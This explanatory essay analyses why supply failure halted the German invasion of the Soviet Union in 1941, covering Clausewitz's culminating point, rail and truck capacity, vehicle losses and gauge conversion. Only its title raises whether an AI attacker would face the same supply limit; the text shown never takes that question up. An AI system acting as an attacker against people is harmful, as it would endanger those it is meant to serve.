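# How supply failure stopped the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, and whether an AI attacker would face the same limit

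## The invasion plan and what a culminating point is

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa. Hitler and his generals intended to destroy the Soviet army, the Red Army, in a single summer. Their forces took Minsk, Smolensk and Kiev, besieged Leningrad and captured hundreds of thousands of prisoners. On 5 December they stopped on the outskirts of Moscow, and the Red Army attacked and pushed them back. Hitler had expected to finish the war within five months, but it went on until May 1945.

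An invading army has to bring most of its fuel, ammunition and spare parts from home. As it advances, the haul gets longer, the vehicles wear out and the same trucks deliver less each week, while a defender who falls back moves closer to his own depots. Historians still dispute how much of the German halt came from these supply problems and how much from battle losses, weather and leadership decisions. Many of them frame the dispute using the idea of a culminating point, which comes from Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon and whose main work was published in 1832, after his death.

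### Clausewitz's culminating point

Clausewitz writes in *On War* that an attack succeeds because the attacker is stronger at that moment, in morale as well as in numbers. That superiority shrinks as he advances, because he loses troops to gain ground that will be useful later in peace negotiations. The attack achieves its object if he is still stronger when the enemy makes peace, but Clausewitz thinks this is rare. Most attacks only get as far as the culminating point, where the remaining force is just strong enough to hold what it has taken and wait for peace. Past that point "the scale turns", and the enemy's counterattack is usually much heavier than the original attack.

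He lists seven causes of the weakening:

1. The attacker has to occupy the territory he came for.
2. He has to leave troops behind to guard the country in his rear, because his communications and his food depend on it.
3. He loses men in action and through sickness.
4. He moves away from his depots of supplies and reinforcements.
5. He has to besiege or blockade fortresses.
6. His efforts slacken.
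7. His allies desert him.

Supply is only part of two of these, the guarding of communications and the distance from depots. An army can therefore culminate even with full supply stores, because too many of its men are dead, ill or on garrison duty. Showing that the German offensive culminated in 1941 does not prove that supply stopped it.

Showing that an attacker reached the culminating point requires comparing both sides, because the defender may be weakening too. Clausewitz allows that the defender's losses can cancel the attacker's or even exceed them, though he says this seldom happens. A commander in the field has poor information for making this comparison, and Clausewitz leaves it to "the fine tact of judgment". He also explains why commanders go too far. They came for territory, so they keep advancing as long as they seem to be ahead, and the habit easily carries them past the point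 where they should have stopped.

Clausewitz holds that defence is the stronger form of war, so he asks why an attacker who halts and defends should be in such danger. Part of his answer, from an earlier chapter of the same book, is that every attack has to pause, and in each pause the attacker becomes a poor kind of defender. Clausewitz compares him to "a bird on a tree". He is camped on ground he has groped his way into, waiting for provisions and reinforcements, while his opponent sits in a prepared position close to fortresses and stores.

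Clausewitz also wrote of a culminating point of victory, which is easy to confuse with the culminating point of the attack. In *Clausewitz and the Culmination Point of Victory*, von Kirchbach (1989) separates them by scale, although he concedes that he cannot prove Clausewitz intended the distinction. He applies the culminating point of the attack to a campaign and the forces at hand or soon available, and the culminating point of victory to the outcome of a war and everything a nation or an alliance can eventually bring to it. On his reading, either side can reach the culminating point of an attack several times within one campaign. An army that stalls, rests, refits and advances again may therefore culminate twice, so the long German pause after Smolensk and the halt before Moscow can each be examined as a culminating point.

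Stahel started his research for *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* from Clausewitz's concept of the culminating point, and concluded that the German offensive had already failed by mid-August 1941. Most histories place the failure at Moscow, in the winter.

### The campaign in outline

Hitler asked for plans against the Soviet Union on 21 July 1940, a month after the defeat of France. *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955), a staff history by the US Department of the Army, gives the figures discussed that day as 80 to 100 German divisions against some 50 to 75 good Soviet divisions in Europe. Ten days later Hitler said the campaign made sense only if it smashed the Soviet Union in one blow. Taking territory would not be enough, he said, and stopping during the winter might be dangerous. He wanted to begin in May 1941 and finish within five months.

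In Clausewitz's terms, the five-month limit meant that Germany had to win before its attack culminated. Stahel attributes the limit to Germany's internal constraints, above all its economy, which Hitler knew required a short war. Hitler also hoped that Soviet raw materials would free Germany from the British blockade.

Ruppelt (2017), in *The Crucial Role of the Operational Artist*, dates the first full draft, by General Erich Marcks, to 5 August 1940, the army's preliminary plan to 5 December and the final plan to 30 March 1941. Hitler issued the governing order, *Führerweisung Nr. 21, Fall Barbarossa* (1940), on 18 December, after a round of staff exercises. Throughout the planning, Hitler and Franz Halder, the chief of the Army General Staff, disagreed about where to concentrate the attack. Halder wanted the main attack to go towards Moscow, and expected that Soviet forces in Ukraine would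 then have to fight facing the wrong way. Hitler's sketch of July 1940 had given more weight to Kiev and the Baltic states. The two men never fully settled the disagreement, and it came up again in August 1941, when the army was already deep in Soviet territory.

In a paper on the German high command in the autumn of 1941, the historian Megargee puts the invading force at 3 million German troops and half a million from allied countries, with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Most of the infantry walked, and the invasion's objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 km from the start line.

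The force advanced in three army groups. Army Group North went through the Baltic states towards Leningrad, Army Group Centre through Minsk and Smolensk towards Moscow, and Army Group South into Ukraine. The few divisions that had tanks and motor transport were concentrated in four panzer groups, which went ahead of the marching infantry. Stahel notes that the whole plan depended on these panzer groups, and that the two largest belonged to Army Group Centre. The panzer groups were to drive deep behind the Soviet armies and encircle them, and the infantry would then catch up and defeat the trapped troops.

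| Date in 1941 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The three army groups attack from East Prussia and occupied Poland |
| Late June to early July | Army Group Centre encircles Soviet armies between Belostok and Minsk |
| 2 July | German and Romanian troops join the attack from Romania |
| July to early August | Army Group Centre takes Smolensk and fights a second encirclement battle there; Army Group South closes a ring at Uman |
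| August and September | Army Group Centre makes no further advance on Moscow for more than a month |
| About 20 August | Hitler overrules the army's proposal to go straight for Moscow and turns forces towards Ukraine |
| 8 September | The siege of Leningrad begins |
| 19 September | Kiev falls |
| 30 September to 2 October | Typhoon, the offensive towards Moscow, opens |
| October | Autumn rain turns the roads to mud |
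| 24 October | Kharkov falls |
| Mid-November | Army Group Centre begins its last push for Moscow |
| 20 November | Army Group South takes Rostov-on-Don |
| 5 December | The push stops at the edge of Moscow, and the Soviet counter-offensive begins |

### The supply plan

German staffs had long planned their supply around speed. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (Davie, 2017) gives the fullest recent description of their method. Between 1866 and 1914, the army planned to rush its troops to the frontier by rail and then march them up to 500 km around the enemy's flank. The troops could live for a little over three weeks on what they carried and what they took from towns on the way. The supply columns fell behind and caught up after the decisive battle, in time for the pursuit. In France in 1940, trucks supplied the troops from depots on the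 border, and the fighting ended before the railway troops had finished restoring the lines.

The Soviet Union did not fit this pattern. The start line ran through Poland, well outside Germany proper. The planners expected to fight two decisive battles, and the second would be too far east for trucks to reach from the frontier. They planned to solve this in four steps.

1. Before the attack, the German national railway, the Reichsbahn, would enlarge the lines across Poland so that trains could fill depots along the border and bring up the troops.
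2. In the border battles, the truck reserve (the army's long-distance columns of heavy trucks) would carry supplies from those depots to the advancing armies.
3. Meanwhile the railway troops would restore a double-track line behind each army group, good for at least 24 train pairs a day, meaning 24 trains in each direction. The line would end in a supply district about 400 km inside Soviet territory. For Army Group Centre this was to be Minsk, and the border depots would move there by rail.
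4. The trucks would then start again from Minsk and support the second decisive battle, around Smolensk, over a further 400 km.

To expand the railways in Poland, the Reichsbahn used 30,000 workers and 300,000 tonnes of the army's own steel. Davie gives a capacity of 198 train pairs a day on the lines running east before the work, and 396 at the border after it. Both figures are theoretical. In January 1941 the army asked for 130 trains a day and got 80.

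The third step carries the most risk, because everything after it depends on its timing. If the railway to Minsk opened late or carried too few trains, the trucks could not move their base forward and would have to keep driving from the border, on round trips that grew longer as the army advanced. The margin was thin even if the railway troops kept to schedule, because Davie estimates that the truck reserve could support the army to about 300 km from its depots, and the plan required it to work over 400 km. The distance to the supply district is uncertain, since a short summary of the same article puts it at 300 km from the border, which would bring at least the first leg within the trucks' range.

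The tonnage was thin too. A German supply train carried about 450 tonnes, so 24 trains for each of three army groups comes to

3 × 24 × 450 = 32,400 tonnes a day.

Davie puts the daily demand of the 135 divisions at 32,000 tonnes. The arithmetic works, but the figure covers only fuel, ammunition and a limited amount of food and fodder, not replacement soldiers, horses or equipment. Later in the war, a single army group needed about 75 trains a day for ordinary operations and more than 100 in heavy fighting. In Clausewitz's terms, the planners had allowed for an advance without losses, or at least one short enough that the losses would not have to be replaced.

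According to the historian Martin van Creveld, as Davie (2024) reports him, the infantry armies took their food from the countryside and received ammunition and fuel by rail, while the truck reserve supplied the panzer groups. Railway delays would then hurt the infantry directly and the panzer groups through their trucks.

The plan made no equivalent provision for a third great battle. Moscow is 1,070 km by rail from Terespol, on the Polish side of the border, but the plan covered supply in detail only as far as Smolensk. After that, the planners expected a pursuit. Their central assumption, which Megargee considers dubious, was that the Soviet system would collapse after its first military defeats.

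### Who ran the railways and who ran the roads

Two separate organisations had to carry this out. Rudolf Gercke, the chief of transport, worked in the Armed Forces High Command and was responsible for rail transport for all the armed services. Eduard Wagner, the Quartermaster General, worked in the Army High Command and was responsible for the army's supplies from the railhead onwards, the railhead being the last station where trains could unload. Wagner had taken up his post on 1 October 1940, in the middle of the planning. He controlled the truck reserve but not the trains that supplied it.

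The railway side was itself divided. Railway troops, who were army engineers, repaired and converted the captured track. New field railway directorates, one for each army group, were to run the trains in a zone that might reach only 200 km behind the front. Behind that zone, the Ministry of Transport was to set up civilian directorates with Reichsbahn staff. Gercke formed the field directorates in March 1941, but the civilian ones followed only in July, after the invasion had begun. Davie describes both as short of staff and equipment and having no experience. A load of ammunition from Germany could pass through the hands of the Reichsbahn, the Polish railway company, a civilian directorate and a field directorate before it reached anyone who worked for Wagner.

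In the French campaign, before Wagner took over, this did little harm, because the Quartermaster General's department hardly needed the railways once the fighting had started. In the Soviet Union the second battle depended on them, and Wagner did not command the troops who were to repair them. He needed a high-capacity line to Minsk, with signals, telephones, water and engine sheds, so that he could fill a supply district. But the railway troops concentrated on keeping close behind the armies, so they converted a lot of track quickly and left the slow work to others. On 3 August 1941, six weeks into the campaign, Halder identified this conflict as the underlying problem.

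The Red Army began the war no better organised, with its logistics divided among four commands. On 1 August 1941 Stalin approved a single Main Directorate of the Rear, with control over military transport, under the army's chief intendant, A. V. Khrulev. In March 1942 Khrulev took charge of the railways as well. Davie observes that he then held the equivalent of three German posts, those of Wagner, Gercke and the Minister of Transport. Germany made no comparable change in 1941.

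### What the planners knew and were told

Supply concerns influenced the planning at first. Hitler wanted to attack in the autumn of 1940, but Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the Armed Forces High Command, persuaded him that the roads and railways of occupied Poland could not support the assembly of a large force. According to the Department of the Army history, Hitler postponed the invasion to May 1941 for this reason and because a winter campaign would be difficult.

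The planners knew very little about the railways on the Soviet side of the border. When army staff asked the Reichsbahn for information in 1940, it had none, because nobody had told it that the Soviet Union was a target. Hitler ended his directive of December 1940 with a warning that grave political and military damage would follow if the preparations became known. Because of this secrecy, the field directorates had to collect what information they could locally in Poland. They did not know which stations existed, let alone the timetables or operating procedures.

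Much of this was in print. Davie lists a Soviet economist's detailed study published in Britain and the United States, an issue of a Soviet propaganda magazine devoted to the railways, and regular articles in a German railway journal. One contributor to the journal had lived in Minsk and in 1940 correctly described the condition of the lines in Soviet-occupied Poland. None of this material reached the army's planners. The specialists tended to underrate the Soviet network. Some expected it to break down as soon as war began, which would have left the Red Army unable to move reserves. That error affects the defender's side of Clausewitz's comparison, because a defender weakens more slowly, if at all, when he can bring up fresh troops.

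General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, changed his advice about the economy after Keitel told him that evidence of economic deficiencies would not influence Hitler. This account comes from an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source than the others. Thomas's report of 13 February 1941 predicted that food and raw material supplies would improve markedly if a rapid conquest captured large stocks intact. Its warnings applied only to a longer war, in which transport, oil, and the delivery of food and raw materials would all be problems, and the Soviet Union would probably not collapse until it had lost the industrial areas of the Urals. Those areas lie far to the east of Moscow and of anything the supply plan covered.

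Megargee judges that men, equipment and munitions were barely sufficient even for the short campaign the generals forecast. He thinks the generals' assumption that the Soviet Union would collapse can only be explained by racial prejudice, reinforced by overconfidence after the victory in France and by bad intelligence. German officers believed that the Red Army had 2 million men, when by 22 June it had more than 5 million. They also overestimated, by 30 to 50 per cent, the number of units it kept in the western military districts. A smaller share of the army than they expected therefore stood near the border, where the trucks could still support a battle.

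## Trucks: how far they could carry supply, and how they wore out

Enough figures survive to estimate how much German truck deliveries fell as the haul grew longer and the vehicles wore out. The estimate changes a good deal with the assumptions, and much of the disagreement over the trucks' role comes from differences in those assumptions.

### From the railhead to the troops

Supplies travelled by road from the railhead in two stages, according to WW2 Clash's *THE LOGISTICS THAT SUPPORT THE BLITZKRIEG*, an enthusiast's account. The truck reserve carried them to the dumps of each army (a command made up of several corps). The divisions' own supply companies collected them there and took them on towards the troops, mostly by horse-drawn wagon in the infantry divisions.

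The truck reserve therefore had a growing distance to cover, because the route from the railhead to the army dump lengthened whenever the army advanced faster than the railway behind it. The divisions' vehicles had about the same distance to cover each week, as long as the dump moved forward with the front. Max Bork, a branch chief in the transport division of the Army General Staff in 1939 and 1940, argues in his postwar study *Comments on Russian Railroads and Highways* that the capacity of roads and railways decides both the speed of land operations and their effective radius.

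Before the invasion, the reserve had three regiments that could carry 19,000 tonnes. The army raised this to 60,000 tonnes, mainly by calling up heavy trucks with trailers from other organisations. Davie's *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* names the main suppliers as the Reichsbahn (the state railway), its haulage company Schenker, and the NSKK, the Nazi party's drivers' corps. About two-thirds of the capacity was new to the reserve, and much of it had been used for haulage inside Germany.

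The army had to borrow trucks on this scale because it had never owned enough. Just before the war began in 1939, only 16 of its 103 divisions were fully motorised, according to figures that Weapons and Warfare takes from van Creveld, and German industry could not build vehicles fast enough to change this. Van Creveld (2023), in *Russian roulette*, a chapter of his 1977 book *Supplying War* later published online, puts some of the blame on Hitler. Hitler loved cars and understood them well, but he wanted quick and spectacular results rather than the long-term work that might have produced a balanced motorised army, so the money and attention went to parades and tanks.

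The army also knew how quickly bad roads could wear out trucks. In Poland in 1939, it lost about half of them that way, and by January 1940 its headquarters was using horse-drawn transport to make up for the shortage.

### The range formula

A truck that has unloaded at an army dump has to go back to the railhead for its next load, usually empty. It drives twice the distance for each delivery, so the whole fleet delivers

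tonnes a day = (capacity × share in working order × km driven a day) ÷ (2 × distance).

Suppose a hundred 5-tonne trucks are all running and each drives 200 km a day. They can deliver 500 tonnes a day to a dump 100 km away. If the dump is 200 km away, they can deliver 250 tonnes a day, because each round trip takes two days.

Davie gives the truck reserve a capacity of 60,000 tonnes and a performance of 9 million tonne-kilometres (a tonne-kilometre is one tonne carried one kilometre). He cites the German army's supply manual, which contained a formula for calculating what motor columns could carry. The 9 million must be a daily figure, because he compares it with the 32,000 tonnes that 135 divisions needed each day. Dividing it by 60,000 tonnes gives 150 km a day loaded, so with the empty return each truck has to drive 300 km a day.

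The formula then gives the distance at which the trucks can just meet the whole demand:

60,000 × 300 ÷ (2 × 32,000) = 281 km.

Davie rounds this to 300 km. The supply plan needed the trucks to work over 400 km, and at that distance the full fleet delivers

60,000 × 300 ÷ (2 × 400) = 22,500 tonnes a day,

which is 70 per cent of the demand. If a third of the trucks are off the road, the figure falls to 15,000 tonnes, or 47 per cent.

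Beyond 281 km, trucks still reach the armies but deliver less than the armies need, and the shortfall grows with distance. This explains an entry in Halder's diary that seems to contradict Davie. On 7 August 1941, Halder noted that heavy trucks could bridge the 400 km from the railheads to Leningrad, Moscow and Poltava. The entry appears in CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*, which uses the diary to check an American wartime estimate of German supply. Trucks could cover 400 km, but they could not supply the whole army at that distance.

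A general short of trucks can also choose to supply fewer divisions. Davie's total averages 237 tonnes a day per division, so 22,500 tonnes would fully supply about 95 of the 135 divisions, and 15,000 tonnes about 63. The rest would have to stand still and live on very little. These counts are too high for a tank force, because motorised divisions use more fuel than the average. How far the trucks can carry supply depends on how many divisions the commander wants to take, which matters for any argument about Moscow.

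### How much capacity Army Group Centre had

The figures so far are for all three army groups combined, but only Army Group Centre was heading for Moscow, and accounts of its share of the trucks differ by more than a factor of two.

WW2 Clash gives each army group a transport regiment able to deliver 20,000 tons a day. Three such regiments add up to Davie's total of 60,000 tons, so 20,000 tons is probably what each regiment's trucks could carry at once rather than what they could deliver each day. A regiment could deliver its full capacity daily only if every truck completed a round trip within the day. At 300 km a day, trucks could do that up to 150 km from the railhead.

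The historian Stolfi, who argues that Army Group Centre could have gone on to Moscow in August, gives a much larger figure. In paragraphs reproduced in an Axis History Forum thread, *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, he writes that the army group's truck columns had a capacity of 45,450 tons on 15 July. He deducts a third for trucks under repair, which leaves a little over 30,000 tons.

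If Davie and Stolfi are both right, the other two army groups shared less than 15,000 tonnes. That is possible, since Army Group Centre had the two largest panzer groups and the truck reserve existed above all to supply panzer groups. Stolfi may also be counting columns that belonged to the armies rather than to the reserve. His figure deserves more weight than the equal split, because he connects it with Wagner's review of the army group's supply on that date, while the equal split looks like a simple division by three. But the two figures may not cover the same trucks, and the difference remains unresolved.

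The plan allotted each army group 24 trains a day, or 10,800 tonnes. If the truck fleet could carry 20,000 tonnes, then with a third of the trucks under repair and the dumps 400 km from the railhead, it could deliver 5,000 tonnes a day. That is less than half the allotment, and the shortage of truck capacity alone would have crippled an offensive beyond Smolensk. If the fleet could carry 45,450 tonnes, it could deliver about 11,400 tonnes a day under the same conditions, slightly more than the full allotment. However, Army Group Centre was the largest of the three and probably needed more than a third of the total.

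Even the larger figure left little to spare. When Hitler turned forces towards Ukraine, he also sent 5,000 tons of truck capacity south, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system*. If those trucks were working, their loss would have cut Army Group Centre's deliveries at 400 km to about 9,500 tonnes a day, below the planned allotment.

In mid-July, Gercke guaranteed the base at Minsk and Molodechno 14 trains a day, carrying 6,300 tons in total. If Stolfi's truck figures are right, Army Group Centre could then move more by road over 400 km than it received by rail, so extra trucks would have had nothing to carry.

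### The fuel the trucks burned

There were no filling stations along the route, so the trucks had to carry enough fuel for the journey out and back. WW2 Clash uses this to explain why 200 km was a long way in the Soviet Union, when a modern truck can cross a continent. The effect is easy to estimate from a truck's fuel consumption.

A truck carrying 5 tonnes might burn 40 litres of petrol every 100 km, an assumed but reasonable figure for a heavy vehicle of the time. Petrol weighs about 0.75 kg a litre, so the truck would burn about 0.3 kg per kilometre. A round trip to a dump 400 km away would burn 240 kg of petrol, just under 5 per cent of the weight of the load.

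For the whole fleet, the fuel burned in a day depends on the kilometres driven, whatever the distance to the dump. A capacity of 60,000 tonnes is 12,000 such trucks, and

12,000 × 300 km × 0.3 kg = 1,080 tonnes a day.

That is more than two trainloads of fuel every day for the supply trucks alone. Close to the railhead the cost hardly shows. Further out, the trucks deliver less while burning the same amount, so their own fuel takes a growing share:

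| Distance from railhead | Delivered before fuel | Delivered after fuel | Share of load burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 281 km | 32,000 t | 30,900 t | 3.4% |
| 400 km | 22,500 t | 21,400 t | 4.8% |
| 400 km, a third of trucks off the road | 15,000 t | 14,300 t | 4.8% |
| 1,070 km (the border to Moscow) | 8,400 t | 7,300 t | 12.8% |

Subtracting the trucks' own fuel shortens the range for full supply from 281 km to 272 km, or to 263 km if bad roads doubled consumption. The loss may be smaller, because Davie's 32,000 tonnes already includes fuel. If some of that fuel was for the supply trucks, subtracting it again counts it twice.

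The trucks' own fuel was thus a minor drain on supply in 1941. Fuel for the round trip would fill the example truck's entire load only if it worked more than 8,000 km from its depot. Distance hurt the Germans mostly because it made each trip take longer.

### Roads and the daily distance

The 300 km a day is the least reliable number in the calculation. At an average of 30 km an hour, a driver would spend ten hours at the wheel, not counting time for loading, unloading, maintenance or waiting at bridges, and would have to do the same the next day.

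Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, calls the Soviet roads grossly inadequate. Most had no hard surface, so they turned to mud in wet weather and in dry weather threw up dust that got into engines and wore them down. The roads were even worse than the Germans had expected, according to Weapons and Warfare, and unusually heavy rain in the first week of July broke them up further. On the way to Leningrad the forests grew thicker and the roads fewer, so the supply trucks got tangled up with the marching infantry. Rain in August turned the roads there into a morass two months before the general autumn mud.

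None of these accounts gives the distance a German truck actually covered in a day. Davie reports that bad weather held Red Army trucks to little more than 100 km a day in January 1945, during the offensive from the Vistula to the Oder. That was a different army in a different country, and in winter, but its trucks did the same kind of work. The next table shows how slower driving would have affected the German fleet of 1941.

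| Km driven a day | Range for full supply, all trucks running | Range with a third off the road | Delivered at 400 km, all running | Delivered at 400 km, a third off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 281 km | 188 km | 22,500 t | 15,000 t |
| 200 | 188 km | 125 km | 15,000 t | 10,000 t |
| 100 | 94 km | 63 km | 7,500 t | 5,000 t |

If trucks cover 200 km a day instead of 300, deliveries fall by as much as if a third of the fleet were lost. Traffic jams and washed-out roads reduce deliveries just as breakdowns do, but they don't show up in a count of lost vehicles.

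One contributor to the forum thread on Barbarossa's logistics estimates that the trucks could bring an average of only 70 tons a day for each division. By that estimate, they could fully supply the 33 motorised divisions but would have nothing left for the others. The contributor does not show the calculation, but 70 tons for each of 135 divisions comes to about 9,500 tons a day. The formula gives that total for a full fleet at 400 km if each truck drives about 125 km a day. The estimate is pessimistic, but well within what the Red Army experienced.

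The 1945 offensive can also be used to check the formula. The Soviet 2nd Guards Tank Army advanced 550 km with a transport regiment of 600 trucks and some tankers, which could carry about 1,800 tons. By the formula, if the trucks covered 100 km a day, they could have delivered about 165 tons a day at the end of the advance. Davie reports that a railway service running on captured equipment brought the army 300 tons of fuel a day, at least 85 per cent of what it used, so the army used at most about 350 tons a day. The formula's figure is less than half of that maximum, which agrees with Davie's judgement that the regiment was too small to support the army on the Oder.

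### Breakdowns, tyres and spare parts

The share of trucks in working order depends on how fast they break down and how fast workshops repair them. Both got worse as the campaign went on.

A truck that drove 300 km a day from 22 June would have covered about 24,000 km by 11 September and nearly 45,000 km by 18 November, much of it on unpaved roads. Wear per tonne delivered also rises with distance. Counting the return trip, a 5-tonne truck drives 40 km for each tonne it delivers to a dump 100 km away, and 160 km if the dump is 400 km away. Each tonne that reached the armies near Smolensk therefore caused several times as much truck wear as one delivered during the border battles.

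Spare parts and especially tyres were short, and the bad roads raised fuel consumption. The army had made the shortage of parts harder to solve by collecting so many kinds of vehicle. Van Creveld counts 2,000 types in the invading force, many of them taken from the occupied countries. Halder recorded half a million cars and trucks at the start, an average of 250 of each type, spread along a front from the Baltic to the Black Sea. A workshop with a broken French truck needed a part for that model, and the nearest one might be with another army group. The truck reserve may have been less varied than the army as a whole, because Davie's account suggests that its columns came mostly from German organisations.

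New vehicles did not make up for the losses. The CIA article concludes that the army had no plans to replace lost equipment before the 1941 campaign ended. The planned train loads also left no room for replacements. Every truck that the field workshops could not repair was therefore a permanent loss, and the remaining trucks had to do its work.

### Vehicle losses from July to November

The published figures measure different things, so they do not form a single curve.

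| Date in 1941 | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 25% | Vehicles that had failed within three weeks of the start | Weapons and Warfare |
| 15 July | 33% | Army Group Centre's truck columns, deduction for repair at any one time | Stolfi |
| 11 September | 22% | Fall in the number of cars and trucks | Halder's diary |
| 18 November | 30%, and another 55% | Fall in the number of cars and trucks from 500,000, and those needing repair | Halder's diary |

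The figures seem to show that the army had more trucks in September than in July, probably because the July figures include vehicles that workshops later repaired, while Halder was recording how far the army had fallen below its starting number. Stolfi's third is also a planning allowance for trucks out of service on any given day, not a count of vehicles lost since June.

Halder's two entries probably use the same definition, and if so the number of vehicles fell by only another 8 percentage points between 11 September and 18 November. That seems a small drop for ten weeks that included the opening of Typhoon and the October mud. But the November entry also lists "another 55 per cent" as needing repair. If that means 55 per cent of the original 500,000 vehicles, which is the natural reading, then 150,000 had gone, 275,000 needed repair and only 75,000 were sound. If it means 55 per cent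 of the 350,000 that remained, about 157,000 were sound. On either reading, fewer than a third of the vehicles that had crossed the border were in good order when Army Group Centre was making its last push for Moscow.

A vehicle that needs repair may still run, so it would be wrong to conclude that 85 per cent of the fleet stood still. The entries also cover every car and truck, including staff cars and the vehicles of the fighting troops, with no separate figure for the truck reserve. The reserve drove further than most units and may have fared worse, or it may have had first call on the workshops. (Megargee's total of 600,000 vehicles does not necessarily conflict with Halder's half a million, because Halder counted only cars and trucks.)

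With those cautions, the formula can be used to estimate limits on what the reserve could deliver in November. If the reserve had shrunk in the same proportion as the rest and every damaged truck kept going, it had 42,000 tonnes of capacity and could deliver 15,750 tonnes a day over 400 km. If only the sound 15 per cent could run, it had 9,000 tonnes of capacity and could deliver about 3,400 tonnes a day. Both results assume 300 km a day, which few trucks can have managed after the October mud, so 15,750 tonnes is probably too high.

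The wartime American estimate shows how hard it was to judge the wear on German trucks from outside. In early 1942, analysts in the Office of the Coordinator of Information, the forerunner of the main US wartime intelligence service, worked from newspaper reports and American army manuals. They assumed that the Germans replaced vehicles as they lost them, and they allowed for wear only by reducing the number of divisions. They estimated a cumulative loss of 2.5 per cent for the date when Halder recorded 22 per cent, and 12.8 per cent for the date when he recorded 30. They concluded that trucks had not been a serious constraint, because they calculated that even in the worst period the Germans needed 10,683 five-ton trucks to cover the shortage at the forward railheads, or 62 per cent of those available for the job. But they also overestimated the supplies the armies needed, by several times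 in the case of ammunition. This partly offset their underestimate of truck losses, and their conclusion carries little weight.

Davie puts the truck reserve's capacity at 20,000 tonnes by the summer of 1942. He gives this figure while discussing the offensive in southern Russia, so it may cover the whole eastern front or only the part that was attacking. If it covers the whole front, capacity had fallen by two-thirds in the year since June 1941.

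### Would reaching Moscow have taken ten times the trucks?

Van Creveld's best-known claim about the trucks is that supplying an advance to Moscow by road instead of rail would have required "at least ten times the number of vehicles actually available". He does not set out his calculation in full. *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, a review on the history blog Book and Sword, criticizes the book for scattering numbers through the text as ornaments and for relying on a verbal model of logistics. Davie's figures can be used to work out what would have to be true for van Creveld's claim to hold.

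To deliver 32,000 tonnes a day over the 1,070 km from the Polish border to Moscow, with every truck running and driving 300 km a day, the army needs

32,000 × 2 × 1,070 ÷ 300 = 228,000 tonnes of capacity,

which is 3.8 times the truck reserve. With a third of the trucks under repair, the multiple rises to 5.7. It reaches ten if the trucks also cover only about 170 km a day. That is a believable distance on those roads, and at 100 km a day the multiple would be 17. So van Creveld's figure is too high for the conditions the planners assumed, and reasonable for the conditions the drivers met.

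Van Creveld also writes that 1,600 trucks would equal one double-track railway line, but this figure is less useful because, as Weapons and Warfare quotes it, it gives no distance. At 5 tonnes each, 1,600 trucks carry 8,000 tonnes, while a restored line with 24 trains a day brought 10,800 tonnes. If the trucks drove 300 km a day, including the return trip, they could match the line only up to 111 km. Over 400 km, it would take 5,760 trucks. His other rule, that railways keep their advantage over trucks beyond about 200 miles (320 km), agrees better with the range in Davie's figures, although van Creveld compares efficiency and Davie asks how far a particular fleet could supply a particular army.

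The railway followed the armies, and by August the Germans were unloading trains at Orsha, well beyond Minsk. The claim about Moscow also wrongly assumes that trucks had to supply the whole invading force from the border. Under the same assumptions that give the multiple of ten, supplying all 135 divisions 400 km beyond the railheads would take 3.7 times the trucks available. The Germans still could not have done this, but most of those divisions were not going to Moscow.

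Wagner's review of July 1941 considered a much smaller force. According to Stolfi, it found that Army Group Centre could supply 17 divisions, seven of them panzer or motorised, in an attack on Moscow while the rest of the army group defended the area around Smolensk. At the average rate, 17 divisions need about 4,000 tonnes a day. If Minsk is 400 km along the line from the border, trucks would have had to carry this 670 km. With a third of the trucks under repair and the rest driving 300 km a day, that would have required 27,000 tonnes of truck capacity. By Stolfi's figure, Army Group Centre had that much, with some to spare for the divisions left behind. At 170 km a day, it would have needed about 47,000 tonnes, slightly more than the capacity of its entire fleet. An attack on that scale was therefore possible on paper in July, if the roads held up and 17 divisions were enough.

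Van Creveld is right that trucks could not replace the railway, but his multiple does not explain why the offensive ran short of supplies later in the year, when the railheads were much closer to Moscow. Davie attributes the later shortages to the low capacity of the railway, where the Germans had not repaired signals and locomotive depots, and to a campaign that lasted much longer than planned.

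## Railways: converting the gauge and running the trains

Soviet rails lay 1,524 mm apart and German rails 1,435 mm, so German locomotives could not use captured track until railway troops had moved one rail. Van Creveld considered this difference in gauge the main cause of the German army's supply problems from August 1941 onwards. Davie (2024), in *A Response to ‘Russia’s Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation’*, disagrees, pointing out that the Germans had already converted some 16,000 km of track by August. German trains could run deep into Soviet territory by then, but the lines could not carry enough of them.

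### Moving the rail

Spikes held most Soviet rails to wooden sleepers. To convert plain track, a crew pulls the spikes from one rail, levers it 89 mm inwards, checks the distance with a gauge bar and spikes it down again. Narrowing a line is easier than widening it because the sleepers are already long enough. Changing the gauge had become almost routine in eastern Poland. As Lotysz recounts in *Narrowing is easier*, the Poles narrowed the old Russian tracks after 1918, the Red Army widened the main lines again after annexing the region in 1939, and the Germans changed them back in 1941.

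Gauge conversion can go very fast with enough labour. In *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, Davie cites the railways of the American South, which narrowed the gauge of 18,500 km of track in 36 hours in 1886. German engineers converted 6,000 km in captured Poland within months in 1915.

Switches take longer to convert than plain track. A switch has movable blades, a crossing where two rails intersect, and guard rails, all set for one gauge, so moving a single rail puts the other parts out of line. Bork reports that station yards, with their many switches, gave the Germans the most trouble.

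Destroyed bridges also held up the work. Railway troops needed heavy girders to rebuild a span, and the girders came by rail. The troops therefore often had to restore the track up to one bridge before they could start on it, and finish that bridge before girders could reach the next. Bork lists nine railway bridges behind Army Group North that the Red Army destroyed between 22 June and 12 July. The Germans reopened them after 7 to 23 days, 15 on average.

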